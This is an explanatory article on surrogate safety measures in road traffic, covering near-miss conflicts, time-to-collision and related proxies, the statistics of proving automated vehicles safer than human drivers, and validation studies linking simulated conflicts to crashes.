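# Surrogate safety measures: how well near-misses, time-to-collision and similar proxies stand in for deaths

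## Why safety is judged by stand-ins rather than deaths

A surrogate safety measure, or proxy, is a quantity other than crashes or deaths that people use to judge how dangerous driving is. Traffic engineers have counted near-collisions at junctions for decades, and developers of self-driving cars log hard braking, close approaches and the moments when a human takes the wheel. People count these events because they happen far more often than fatal crashes. It is much harder to establish whether they rise and fall with fatal crashes.

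Road deaths are usually measured by the fatality rate, the expected number of deaths per unit of travel. US agencies give it per 100 million vehicle miles. In its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the 2025 rate at 1.10, based on an estimated 36,640 deaths. That is one death per 91 million miles, approximately. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 7,000 years to drive that far.

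The denominator of such a rate is exposure, the amount of travel or the number of encounters in which harm could occur. For a stretch of road, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) calculates exposure by multiplying traffic volume by the length of the stretch and the years of observation. The risk per mile can still vary widely from place to place. NHTSA estimates 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island for 2025 and 1.59 in New Mexico, so a fleet that drove only in Rhode Island could have a death rate well below the national figure but higher than that of other drivers in the state.

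This matters a lot for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, with or without a person ready to take over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a Level 4 system as one that drives without human help, but only under conditions its developer has set in advance, such as certain streets in daylight and dry weather. A fair comparison sets such a system against human drivers under the same conditions, as Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues argued in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), a framework from the US research institute RAND.

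### What follows from a record without deaths

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true fatality rate is λ per mile, the chance of this happening is about e^(−λn). At 95% confidence, we can reject any λ that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the fatality rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

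A 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, made the calculation famous in the self-driving debate. It used the equivalent formula n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles needed, C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving one mile without a death. With the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

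With the 2025 rate of 1.10 the requirement comes to 272 million miles, so a decade has changed almost nothing. NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2026 is lower, at 1.02, as Potter reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, and would push the requirement up to 294 million. (The full-year figure is the better benchmark. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.)

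Shorter records are very weak evidence about death rates. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over that distance. A fleet with ten times that rate would still have had about an 87% chance of no deaths.

The often-quoted 275 million miles would show an ADS to be as safe as a human driver only if the fleet drove them without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and has only a 5% chance of having none. The chance is about 9% for a fleet 20% safer and about 22% for one twice as safe. The figure is therefore a minimum, and a fleet that is neither close to perfect nor lucky would need to drive farther.

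### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Once deaths occur, the analyst has to distinguish the number of deaths in the fleet from the number that human drivers would have caused over the same miles. Both counts vary by chance. For rare independent events, the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected count, so it grows more slowly than the count, and with enough miles the gap between the two counts stands out from the chance variation.

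Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is a given fraction A safer than human drivers. Their formula is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ = (1 − A)λ₀ the fleet's. The number 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. In terms of deaths, the fleet must drive until human drivers would have caused about 6.2 × (1 − A)/A² of them. For a 20% improvement that makes 124 deaths at the human rate against 99 in the fleet. The gap of 25 is two and a half times the scatter of 10, which is just what the formula demands.

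At a 5% improvement, the counts have to reach roughly 2,350 and 2,230 before the gap is as clear. Because the formula for the required distance has A² in the denominator, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Kalra and Paddock estimate 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement and 215 billion for a 5% improvement, which would take their hundred cars nearly 10,000 years. Ruling out a rate worse than the human one takes far fewer miles. If the fleet causes no deaths, it only has to drive as far as human drivers would to cause three.

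Their main results stand below beside the same sums for the 2025 fatality rate. All benchmark rates are per 100 million miles.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths, 2013 rate (1.09) | Deaths, 2025 rate (1.10) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 272 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
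| Own rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion miles | 8.7 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the benchmark | 11.3 billion miles | 11.2 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Even these distances are too short, because the formula treats the human rate as a known constant. NHTSA's figure fell 20%, from 1.38 in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025, so a fleet shown to be 20% safer than the drivers of 2021 would be only about as safe as the drivers of 2025. Sources also disagree about the same period. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, gives a rate of 1.12 for those six months, about 10% above NHTSA's 1.02. In a study looking for a 5% improvement, the choice between these benchmarks would affect the result more than the improvement itself.

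The comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes. National crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so an automated vehicle that crashes at the average rate sits, as Goodall (2021) put it, "somewhere between drunk and sober". Developers also update the software regularly, so a fleet is unlikely to drive eleven billion miles on one unchanged version. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that after an update, past performance may no longer reflect how safe the current system is.

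Crashes and injuries are easier to study than deaths, as the right-hand columns show. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at the robotaxi company Waymo, argued in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023) that the spread of driverless ride-hailing was bringing researchers close to judging an automated driving system by its crash record, as they once judged seat belts and airbags. That is real progress on the original problem, but a crash count doesn't show how many of the crashes are fatal. The crash rate for human drivers is also uncertain, because many crashes are never reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true human rate is about 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported 190.

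Road engineers had the same problem long before there were self-driving cars to test. Any one junction has few crashes, and their timing is a matter of chance. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes counting crashes as a slow way to find out that a junction needs repair, and as useless for a design that hasn't been built. It proposes simulating traffic and counting the near-misses instead.

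### From conflicts to deaths

The bet behind that alternative is easier to examine as a product of three factors. A traffic conflict is an encounter that would end in a collision if nobody changed speed or course. Then:

deaths per mile = conflicts per mile × crashes per conflict × deaths per crash

Suppose there are 2,000 conflicts per million miles, one conflict in 1,000 ends in a crash, and 0.6% of crashes kill one person each. That gives 2 crashes per million miles, or 200 crashes and 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. These crash and death rates are close to the real American figures of 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a ratio of 0.57%. The conflict figures are invented, and a stricter or looser definition of a conflict would change them a great deal.

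The equation is true by arithmetic if every crash starts as a conflict. A car that slides off an icy bend on its own had no conflict with another road user, so the analyst has to either widen the definition of a conflict to include such crashes or add them separately.

The attraction of measuring early in the chain is enormous. About 96 events are enough to pin down a rate to within 20%, on the formula behind the middle row of the table. With the invented numbers, a fleet would meet 96 deaths in 8 billion miles, 96 crashes in 48 million miles, and 96 conflicts in 48,000 miles. One car that never stopped could cover those 48,000 miles in eighty days. (Conflicts cluster in rush hours and at bad junctions, so the real distance would be longer, though nowhere near billions.)

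After eighty days, the tester has measured the number of conflicts per mile. The expected number of crashes over 48,000 miles is about 0.1, so the tester learns almost nothing about crashes per conflict, and even less about deaths per crash. The tester has to take those two rates from elsewhere, typically the record of human drivers, and assume they hold for the new vehicle or road. Halving the number of conflicts would cut deaths from 1.2 to 0.6 per 100 million miles only if conflicts still led to crashes, and crashes to deaths, as often as before.

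An ADS gives particular reason to doubt this, because it perceives and brakes differently from a person, and those differences affect how many conflicts end in contact. Its conflict count could overstate or understate the danger. For example, a system with faster reactions might turn fewer of its conflicts into crashes, so the count would make it look more dangerous than it is.

### Leading and lagging measures

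Safety engineers have their own names for the two ends of this chain. In the vocabulary of Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, lagging measures are observations of actual harm: crashes, injuries, deaths, and the costs that follow from them. Leading measures are "proxy measures of driving behaviors correlated to safety outcomes". They come earlier and in larger numbers, which gives them what the RAND team called a canary-in-the-coal-mine quality. (Uber's self-driving division had asked RAND for the framework in 2017.)

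Most of the evidence on road traffic and automated vehicles uses four leading measures. Conflicts are themselves a step in the chain of events that can end in a death. Time-to-collision (TTC) measures how close an encounter came to a crash, as the number of seconds left until contact if both road users keep their present speed and path. Hard braking, a deceleration beyond a set threshold, is a common response to a conflict and can be recorded without observing the other vehicle. Disengagements are switches from automated to human control during driving, initiated by either a person or the system, and some involve no dangerous encounter.

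Fraade-Blanar and colleagues wrote that the link between any such measure and the outcome should not depend on circumstances. A proxy that tracks crashes well at high speed but poorly at low speed is therefore a poor one. They also noted that the link covers the risk of collision but not the risk of injury, which depends on other things, such as the fragility of the person the car hits. Even a leading measure that works as intended therefore does not cover the deaths-per-crash step of the chain. For both hard braking and TTC, the team listed as a weakness that the relation to actual harm depends on the driver's abilities and the brakes, both of which affect the number of crashes per conflict.

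In practice, proxy scores for automated vehicles are also hard to compare with human driving. Police and hospitals record human crashes and deaths, but ordinary cars in 2018 collected almost none of the leading measures, and a human driver has no disengagements to count. A developer may therefore know its own proxy score precisely but have no human figure to compare it with. TRL, a British transport research group, considered how a future UK regulator could monitor automated vehicles in service in its report *In use monitoring of AVs*. It recommended combining leading and lagging indicators because it judged that a single measure from traffic statistics would not be enough.

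The RAND team also said a good measure should be valid, reliable, feasible to collect and "non-manipulatable", meaning hard to game. In their illustrative ratings, deaths per mile scored medium on feasibility and high on the other three criteria. Disengagements in a closed-course test scored high on feasibility, but medium on reliability and low on both validity and resistance to gaming.

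## Traffic conflicts and time-to-collision: what is measured

In 1968 Perkins and Harris, two researchers at General Motors, described a way to judge the danger of a junction without waiting for crashes. Observers stood at the roadside and counted evasive manoeuvres, such as sudden braking and swerving. This was quick, but each observer had to decide whether a manoeuvre was sudden enough to count. In 1972 Hayward proposed a more objective scale, time-to-collision (TTC), which is the number of seconds left until contact.

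A traffic conflict is an observable situation in which road users risk colliding if none of them changes speed or course. Amundsen and Hydén published this definition, which researchers had agreed on, in 1977. Gettman and Head still used it in *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, a 2003 report for the Federal Highway Administration.

This definition describes a situation, whereas the General Motors observers counted drivers' reactions, so the two can disagree. A driver who never sees the other car doesn't brake or swerve, so an observer has no manoeuvre to count, however close the cars come. If a nervous driver brakes for a car that would have passed well clear, an observer would count a conflict that the 1977 definition would exclude.

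Gettman and Head wrote that conflict counts were still uncertain because field observers' judgments were subjective. Measuring time-to-collision instead required instrumented vehicles or detailed video from several angles, along with many hours of human analysis. Software now does most of that analysis.

### From sensors to trajectories

The software first detects each road user in each frame of a recording. It then links the detections into trajectories, smooths them, and calculates speeds and distances for every pair of road users several times a second. It uses these speeds and distances to calculate the safety measure, so any error in the trajectories affects the result.

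Salah, Li and Wang (2026) compared the sensors in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*. Cameras are cheap, but the software must estimate depth from a flat image, which is harder in darkness and glare. Lidar measures distance directly with laser pulses. A roadside lidar unit covers a full circle out to about 100 metres, though heavy rain, fog and snow reduce its range. Drones have a clear view from above but can't stay up for long. Espadaler-Clapés and colleagues flew a swarm of them over two junctions in Manchester, and Maji and Ghosh used drones to study 23 roundabouts in India.

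Salah and colleagues point out that tracking software tends to lose road users or swap their identities when they are close together and negotiating who goes first. Errors at these moments matter most for measuring conflicts, so a tracker can score well on standard tests and still be useless for finding conflicts.

A small error in measured speed can change the TTC a lot. If a car is 1.5 m behind another and closing at 1 m/s, the TTC is 1.5 s. If the tracker gets the closing speed wrong by 0.5 m/s, the TTC comes out as 1 s or 3 s. Islam and Das (2026), in *HERMES*, cite work by Liu and others which found that software measured post-encroachment time (defined below) more robustly than TTC. Both measurements were less reliable than values from accurate trajectories.

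Vehicles can also record their own encounters. The largest collection of this kind comes from SHRP2, an American study that fitted more than 3,300 volunteers' vehicles with cameras, forward radar and other sensors between 2010 and 2013. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, reconstructed trajectories for 6,664 of its crashes and near-crashes. A near-crash is an event that analysts reviewing the recordings judged to need a rapid evasive manoeuvre. The radar covered only the road ahead, so they had to leave out events where the danger came from behind.

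### The formulas

Take two vehicles in the same lane. Let g be the gap between the leader's rear bumper and the follower's front bumper, and let Δv be the closing speed, the follower's speed minus the leader's. Then, as long as the follower is faster:

TTC = g / Δv

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking the follower needs to avoid contact. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a loses a closing speed of Δv over a distance of Δv²/(2a). Setting that distance equal to the gap gives:

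DRAC = Δv² / (2g)

DRAC is therefore also Δv/(2 × TTC). At the same TTC, a driver closing twice as fast needs to brake twice as hard.

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to paths that cross. If the first road user leaves the shared spot at time t₁ and the second arrives there at t₂, then:

PET = t₂ − t₁

PET records what happened, so it requires no assumption about what the road users would have done next. But its value is known only after the encounter is over, as Salah and colleagues stress, so it can't be used to warn anyone about that encounter. TTC is available while the encounter is still developing, so it can trigger a warning or serve as a reward when engineers train driving software.

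Two cars can also pass each other with a very short PET but no TTC. For example, say their paths cross in a square 2 m wide. The first car is 4.5 m long, 20 m from the square and travelling at 10 m/s, so it enters the square after 2 s and clears it after 2.65 s. The second car is 36 m away and travelling at 12 m/s, so it arrives after 3 s. The PET is 0.35 s, which would frighten most people. But the cars were never on a collision course, so there is no TTC and, on a strict reading of the 1977 definition, there was no conflict.

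### Minimum TTC and thresholds

TTC changes throughout an encounter, so analysts usually keep the lowest value and count a conflict if it falls below a threshold. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 s as a common choice, and stricter studies use thresholds as low as about 1 s. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) used 2 s and found that 41% of lane changes made after encountering a crash fell below that threshold, compared with 16% of ordinary mandatory lane changes and 9% of discretionary ones.

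A low minimum TTC can occur in normal driving. Suppose a driver approaches a stationary car, brakes gently at 2 m/s² and stops 2 m behind it. When the gap is down to 4 m, the closing speed is 2.8 m/s and the TTC is 1.4 s. This normal stop counts as a conflict at the 1.5 s threshold because TTC does not account for the driver's braking. DRAC at that moment is only 1 m/s².

The right threshold depends on speed and on who is driving. Let R be the driver's reaction time and b the hardest braking available. If the leader keeps its speed, the follower covers RΔv of the gap before the brakes come on and then needs another Δv²/(2b). Dividing the total by Δv gives the shortest TTC at which braking still prevents contact:

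shortest safe TTC = R + Δv / (2b)

Jiao and colleagues cite an average of 1 to 1.3 s for people to respond to an obstacle. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking of 6 m/s², a driver closing at 5 m/s needs a TTC of at least 1.4 s to avoid a collision. A driver closing at 25 m/s, such as one approaching a stationary motorway queue, needs 3.1 s. A threshold of 1.5 s is therefore reasonable for slow city traffic but far too short for the motorway queue. An automated driving system that reacted in 0.3 s would need only 0.7 s and 2.4 s in the same two situations, so a threshold designed for human drivers doesn't mean the same thing for automated ones.

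Thresholds for PET vary even more. Salah and colleagues cite a general limit of up to 6 s, which would include many routine crossings at a busy junction. Every threshold involves a trade-off, because making it strict enough to exclude ordinary driving leaves few events to count. Forecasts also become less accurate as they extend further ahead. Islam and Das report a finding by Chen and others that TTC performed worse for forecasts of more than about two seconds.

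The minimum TTC also leaves out how long the danger lasted, so Minderhoud and Bovy proposed two measures in 2001. Time-exposed TTC adds up the time that TTC spends below the threshold. Time-integrated TTC adds up the difference between the threshold and the current TTC over that time, so it also reflects how far TTC fell below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 1.5 s. One driver drops to a TTC of 1 s for half a second, and another stays at 1.2 s for four seconds. The first driver has the lower minimum, but the second has eight times the exposure and a time-integrated value of 1.2 s² against 0.25 s². Which driver is more dangerous is an empirical question. The exposure and time-integrated measures both keep the core assumptions of TTC, as Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues point out in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025), so they miss what TTC misses.

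### Same TTC, different danger

A car 10 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s and a car 50 m behind and closing at 25 m/s both have a time-to-collision (TTC) of 2 s. The first driver needs to brake at 1.25 m/s², which passengers would barely notice, while the second needs 6.25 m/s², which is emergency braking.

Reaction time widens the difference. After one second without braking, both gaps have halved and the required braking has doubled, to 2.5 and 12.5 m/s². No ordinary car can brake at 12.5 m/s². If the second driver then brakes at 6 m/s², the cars still collide at a closing speed of 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. Gettman and Head described a dispute among researchers on this point. A lower TTC means a collision is more likely, but it doesn't directly indicate how severe the collision would be, because the measure doesn't include speed.

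DRAC corrects this, but it assumes that the following driver brakes immediately. In 2015, Kuang and others added a reaction time and called the measure modified DRAC. This is more realistic, but an analyst watching a recording cannot know the particular driver's reaction time.

### When both cars drive at the same speed

If one car follows 5 m behind another and both travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero, which by both measures means there is no risk of a collision.

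Then the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and one second later the follower brakes equally hard. During that second the gap shrinks by 3 m and the closing speed rises to 6 m/s. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 6 m/s and the remaining 2 m is gone in a third of a second. The cars collide 1.33 s after the leader starts braking. To avoid this, the follower would have needed a gap of 30 m.

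TTC does not drop below 1.5 s until about half a second after the leader starts braking, and by then contact is only 0.85 s away. Modified TTC, a version by Ozbay and others, assumes constant acceleration where Hayward assumed constant speed. It falls to 1.3 s as soon as the leader brakes but, like TTC, is infinite before then.

*A Short-Term Storytelling Framework for Understanding Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025) helps show where these failures come from. Every such measure assumes a story about what the two drivers will do over the next few seconds. The framework writes the stories behind ten measures as codes, each with one part for the leader, one for the follower and one for the kind of number the measure produces. The codes make the assumptions easy to compare, but the paper does not test on real trajectories whether a measure works better when its story fits the encounter.

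The table gives six of the ten measures for the encounters above, assuming a reaction time of 1 s and maximum braking of 6 m/s². In the first two encounters the leader is stationary. TTC with disturbance (TTCD) is the time it would take to make contact if the leader braked as hard as possible. The proportion of stopping distance (PSD) is the gap divided by the distance the follower needs to stop, so a value below 1 means the follower can't stop in time. The stopping distance index (SDI) indicates whether the follower would come to rest behind the leader.

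| Measure | Leader's story | Follower's story | 10 m gap, closing at 5 m/s | 50 m gap, closing at 25 m/s | 5 m gap, both at 30 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTC | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed | 2 s | 2 s | Infinite |
| DRAC | Keeps its speed | Brakes at once, just hard enough | 1.25 m/s² | 6.25 m/s² | 0 |
| Modified DRAC | Keeps its speed | Reacts, then brakes just hard enough | 2.5 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² | 0 |
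| TTCD | Brakes fully | Keeps its speed | 2 s | 2 s | 1.3 s |
| PSD | Stands still | Brakes fully at once | 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| SDI | Brakes fully | Reacts, then brakes fully | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Only PSD and SDI separate the first encounter from both of the others. PSD treats the vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle, so at 30 m/s it would flag any driver less than 75 m behind another. SDI more sensibly assumes the scenario in the braking example, but at that speed it would still flag everyone following at less than 30 m. On a busy motorway, many people follow that closely for miles without crashing.

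The underlying problem is that these six formulas omit the probability that the leader will brake hard. TTC and DRAC in effect set it to zero, and TTCD and SDI set it to one. The actual probability is somewhere in between and depends on the traffic ahead, which the formulas also omit.

### Crossing paths and sideswipes

The basic TTC formula also requires both vehicles to be moving along the same line. If a car approaches from a side street, there is no leader or follower and the formula is undefined. If a lorry drifts sideways towards a car travelling at the same forward speed in the next lane, the formula returns infinity, although the two might be about to collide.

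Two-dimensional TTC deals with this by tracking the outlines of the vehicles. The version by Guo and others (2023) calculates one time for the forward direction and one for the sideways direction. Each time counts only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment. The smaller of the valid times is the TTC. If the drifting lorry is 1 m from the car and approaching at 0.5 m/s, the TTC is 2 s, provided they are still alongside each other by then.

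Other methods do the geometry differently. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) draws lines from the corners of each vehicle in the direction of their relative motion and takes the shortest distance at which a line meets the other vehicle. The lane-change study above instead moved both rectangles forward in time until they first overlapped. Extra dimensions can matter even when the simple formula applies. Salah and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Li and others in which one-dimensional values differed from higher-dimensional ones by roughly 20%, even for TTCs below 1.5 s.

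Guo's version assumes both vehicles point in the same direction, which is false in a sharp lane change or a roundabout. Behera and colleagues corrected for differences in heading and extended the measure to lorries with trailers, whose tractor and trailer can point in different directions. They tested the new measures on 30 simulated collisions in which a lorry cut in front of a car. The new measures correctly identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for the existing formula, and their average error in predicting the time of a sideswipe was about 20% smaller.

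That is a clear improvement, though the test was small and entirely simulated. The measure still assumes constant speed and heading over the forecast (a second version assumes constant acceleration). This is often wrong at junctions, because people turn, yield and change their minds. Islam and Das note that TTC can then raise a false alarm when a driver is already taking evasive action, or miss a danger that isn't yet apparent from anyone's current path.

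Jiao and colleagues tested Guo's measure on SHRP2 recordings. Among 93 crashes and near-crashes that involved crossing or turning, it could not detect as many as 80% at any alarm threshold. In rear-end events, it could detect 90%, with about 91% of its alarms correct.

### Measures learned from driving data

Researchers can train a model on recorded traffic to recognize danger, instead of refining by hand their assumptions about how events will unfold. The result depends on the training data.

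Some models learn to predict a conventional measure. *hia-gat* (2026) labels freeway risk partly by TTC, for pairs of vehicles in the same lane that are closing at more than half a foot per second, and uses a second measure for lane-change sideswipes. A neural network trained on such labels can forecast a low TTC from the surrounding traffic, but it also learns the labels' errors, including any failure of TTC to flag tailgating.

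Islam and Das built a network that models a whole junction at once, with vehicles and pedestrians as nodes and their interactions as links. The usual measures are calculated for one pair of road users at a time and miss chains of events, such as one car yielding and the car behind having to brake. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the network detected 95.7% of conflict sequences, and 91.5% at a second, similar junction where it had not been trained. The network predicts conflicts, not crashes, so these figures measure only how well it finds what its designers labelled as conflicts.

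Jiao and colleagues did without danger labels entirely. Their generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) learns from normal driving how much space road users keep between them in a given context, such as a particular combination of speeds and directions. It then scores how unusually small the current spacing is. If S is the spacing that people normally keep in context X, and s is the spacing now, then:

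GSSM = log₁₀ [ ln 0.5 / ln P(S > s | X) ]

The expression in brackets is the number of encounters in the same context needed for an even chance that at least one is as close as this one or closer. If 99% of normal spacings are larger than the current one, that number is 69 and the score is 1.8. If 99.99% are larger, the number is about 6,900 and the score is 3.8.

The team tested GSSM on 2,591 SHRP2 events. With the alarm set to catch at least 90% of them, 81% of GSSM's alarms were correct, compared with 67% for two-dimensional TTC. At their most accurate settings, GSSM warned a median of 2.6 s before impact and two-dimensional TTC 2.8 s. GSSM's accuracy advantage came mainly from lane changes, merging and crossing. In rear-end events, the two performed about equally on a combined measure of detection and false alarms.

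These results call for caution because only 110 of the 2,591 events were crashes, and the rest were near-crashes. The SHRP2 records also don't identify which nearby vehicle was the dangerous one, so the study chose it by a vote among the competing measures, including several versions of GSSM. It excluded events without a clear result, which removed almost half of the original 4,875 events and more than half of the 282 crashes. The test therefore favours events in which the measures already agreed.

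GSSM assumes that, in the same context, less space always means more risk, and that unusual closeness is what makes an encounter dangerous. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) dispute the second assumption in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, because rare situations can be harmless and common ones hazardous. For example, if nearly everyone on a road tailgates, a measure of unusualness will classify that as normal.

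Li and colleagues used crashes and near-crashes as training material, but got around the problem that nobody can say exactly how dangerous each instant was. Their model only needs to know which of two moments was worse. A moment near the end of a crash sequence, for example, should usually score higher than an earlier one, and a moment from a dangerous encounter higher than one from a normal encounter. Physics supplies further pairs. If R is the score the model assigns, the training assumes that:

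P(moment A is riskier than moment B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Training then adjusts the model's scores to make the known comparisons as probable as possible. Using comparisons provides many training examples from a small dataset. The 100-Car study, an earlier project with instrumented cars, supplied 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones, and each training run drew about 10,000 comparisons from them.

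The team then tested the model on SHRP2 crashes, which it had not been trained on. Across alarm settings that catch between 90% and 100% of crashes, the new model avoided false alarms in an average of 86% of safe sequences, compared with 77% for GSSM and 52% for two-dimensional TTC. A model trained only on simulation did very badly on real driving.

Both studies excluded braking harder than 1.5 m/s² from their safe examples. This made the task somewhat easier than in real traffic, because firm but routine braking tends to cause false alarms.

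The comparison model also assumes that danger builds up in other crashes much as it did in a few hundred recorded sequences, nearly all of them from human drivers. Because it learns only from comparisons, its scores rank moments by danger without giving the probability of a crash. Adding up a fleet's scores therefore doesn't give the number of crashes to expect.

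## Whether places with more conflicts have more crashes

Conflict counts can stand in for crash counts only if places with more conflicts also tend to have more crashes. Researchers check this by counting conflicts at several junctions and comparing the counts with crash records for the same junctions. When the two match well, they call the method valid, but they can mean three different things by "valid".

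A city that can afford to rebuild five of its 80 junctions needs a measure that ranks them correctly. To judge whether a rebuild is worth its cost, the city also needs to know how many crashes the junction would have without it. After the rebuild, it needs a measure that shows whether the change helped.

A measure can rank places well by crashes but fail to show whether a change made one of them safer. Traffic volume ranks junctions well because busy junctions have more crashes. But if retiming a junction's signals halves its crashes, the volume may stay the same.

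An early report from the U.S. Department of Transportation required simulated conflicts to rank junction designs in roughly the same order as conflicts observed on real roads, but not to match the number of crashes. This is a modest standard because it only compares one conflict count with another.

### The crash-to-conflict ratio

Ezra Hauer, a Canadian road-safety researcher, proposed a model for the first step of the chain from conflicts to crashes to deaths. If C is the number of conflicts at a junction per year and π is the number of crashes per conflict, then:

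expected crashes per year = C × π

The analyst estimates the crash-to-conflict ratio, π, at junctions with good crash records and applies it to places that have only a conflict count. The ratio can differ between kinds of encounter, so the Federal Highway Administration (1985) estimated separate ratios for several collision types at each of four types of junction.

Hauer and Gårder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, defined validity in a way researchers could measure. They considered a method valid if its estimates of expected crashes are unbiased and precise enough for the purpose. Validity is therefore a matter of degree, and conflict counts have to be compared with other ways of estimating expected crashes, including crash records.

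Errors in C and in π both reduce the precision. If they are independent, the relative errors combine as squares:

(error in crashes)² ≈ (error in C)² + (error in π)²

Suppose an observer counts 100 conflicts, which gives a chance error of about 10%, and π varies by 30% from one junction to another. The error in the estimate is then about 32%. A record of ten crashes is equally precise, but it takes two and a half years to collect at a junction with four crashes a year, and twenty years at a junction with one crash every two years. Counting conflicts therefore saves more time where crashes are rarer. Counting more than 100 conflicts hardly helps, because even a perfect count would leave the 30% error in π.

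### Simulated conflicts at 83 junctions

The FHWA validation of 2008 tested how well simulated conflicts rank junctions by crashes and predict crash numbers, using 83 four-way junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia. The team built each junction in the traffic simulator VISSIM and ran the morning peak hour five times. Its software then searched for conflicts, using a TTC threshold of 1.5 s. The average junction had 56 simulated conflicts per hour and, according to insurance claims, 38 real crashes per year. The team counted only crashes between vehicles, so the test left out pedestrians, cyclists and cars that ran off the road.

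The rank correlation between conflicts and crashes was 0.463, where 1 means both put the junctions in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. That is well above what chance would produce, but ranking the junctions by average daily traffic did better on every comparison.

| Test against crash records | Simulated conflicts | Traffic volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation, all crashes | 0.463 | 0.788 |
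| Rank correlation, rear-end crashes | 0.473 | 0.798 |
| Rank correlation, lane-change crashes | 0.469 | 0.712 |
| R² of the best prediction model | 0.41 | 0.68 |

R² is roughly the share of the variation in crashes that a model accounts for. A value of 0.41 is respectable in this field. FHWA cites earlier crash models for other sets of junctions with values between 0.25 and 0.41. But at these 83 junctions, a traffic count predicted crashes much better, and counting traffic costs far less than building 83 simulations.

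Crossing crashes are missing from the table because the simulation produced almost no crossing conflicts. They made up 0.2% of simulated conflicts, while crossing crashes made up 20% of real crashes. The shortage is partly due to rules the team added to make simulated cars give way, because the cars sometimes drove straight through each other. At one junction, these rules cut crossing conflicts from 22 to 4.

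The choice of simulator made an even bigger difference. FHWA simulated the morning peak at another junction in four programs, which gave 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts. A crash-to-conflict ratio estimated in one program would not apply in another.

### Busy places have more of both

Conflicts and crashes both increase with traffic, so they would be correlated even if conflict counts added no information about danger beyond traffic volume. Suppose volume accounts for two thirds of the variation in each, and the remaining variation in conflicts is unrelated to the remaining variation in crashes. Their correlation would then be √(2/3) × √(2/3) = 0.67. This is higher than the correlation FHWA found, yet in this example conflict counts would be no help in finding junctions that are unusually dangerous for their traffic.

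In *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique*, Oppe (1977) found no substantial relation between conflicts and accidents in the literature. He thought that traffic volume probably played an important part in whatever relation there was.

FHWA tested whether junctions with more conflicts than their traffic volume predicts also have more crashes than it predicts. It found 20 junctions with significantly more crashes than predicted and 12 with significantly more conflicts. Only one junction was on both lists, while two random lists of those lengths would share about three. FHWA also ranked the junctions by their excess in two ways, and the rank correlations between excess crashes and excess conflicts were 0.001 and 0.033.

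The simulated junctions were probably too alike. Judging by the scatter in FHWA's fitted models, real crash rates typically differed from the volume-based prediction by about 39%, and simulated conflicts by only about 16%. A simulator takes traffic volumes as an input, but its drivers follow the same rules everywhere, so a hedge that hides oncoming cars from real drivers doesn't add to the simulated conflict count.

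FHWA considered these tests somewhat unsuitable, partly because its crash and conflict models curved in opposite directions as traffic grew. It had also simulated only the morning peak, while the crashes had happened at all hours. At some junctions daily traffic was 20 times the peak-hour volume, and at one it was 51 times. The result is better evidence against the simulation than against conflicts in general. Later tests of the same software did not settle the matter. In *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues described practical experience with it as limited and the results as mixed.

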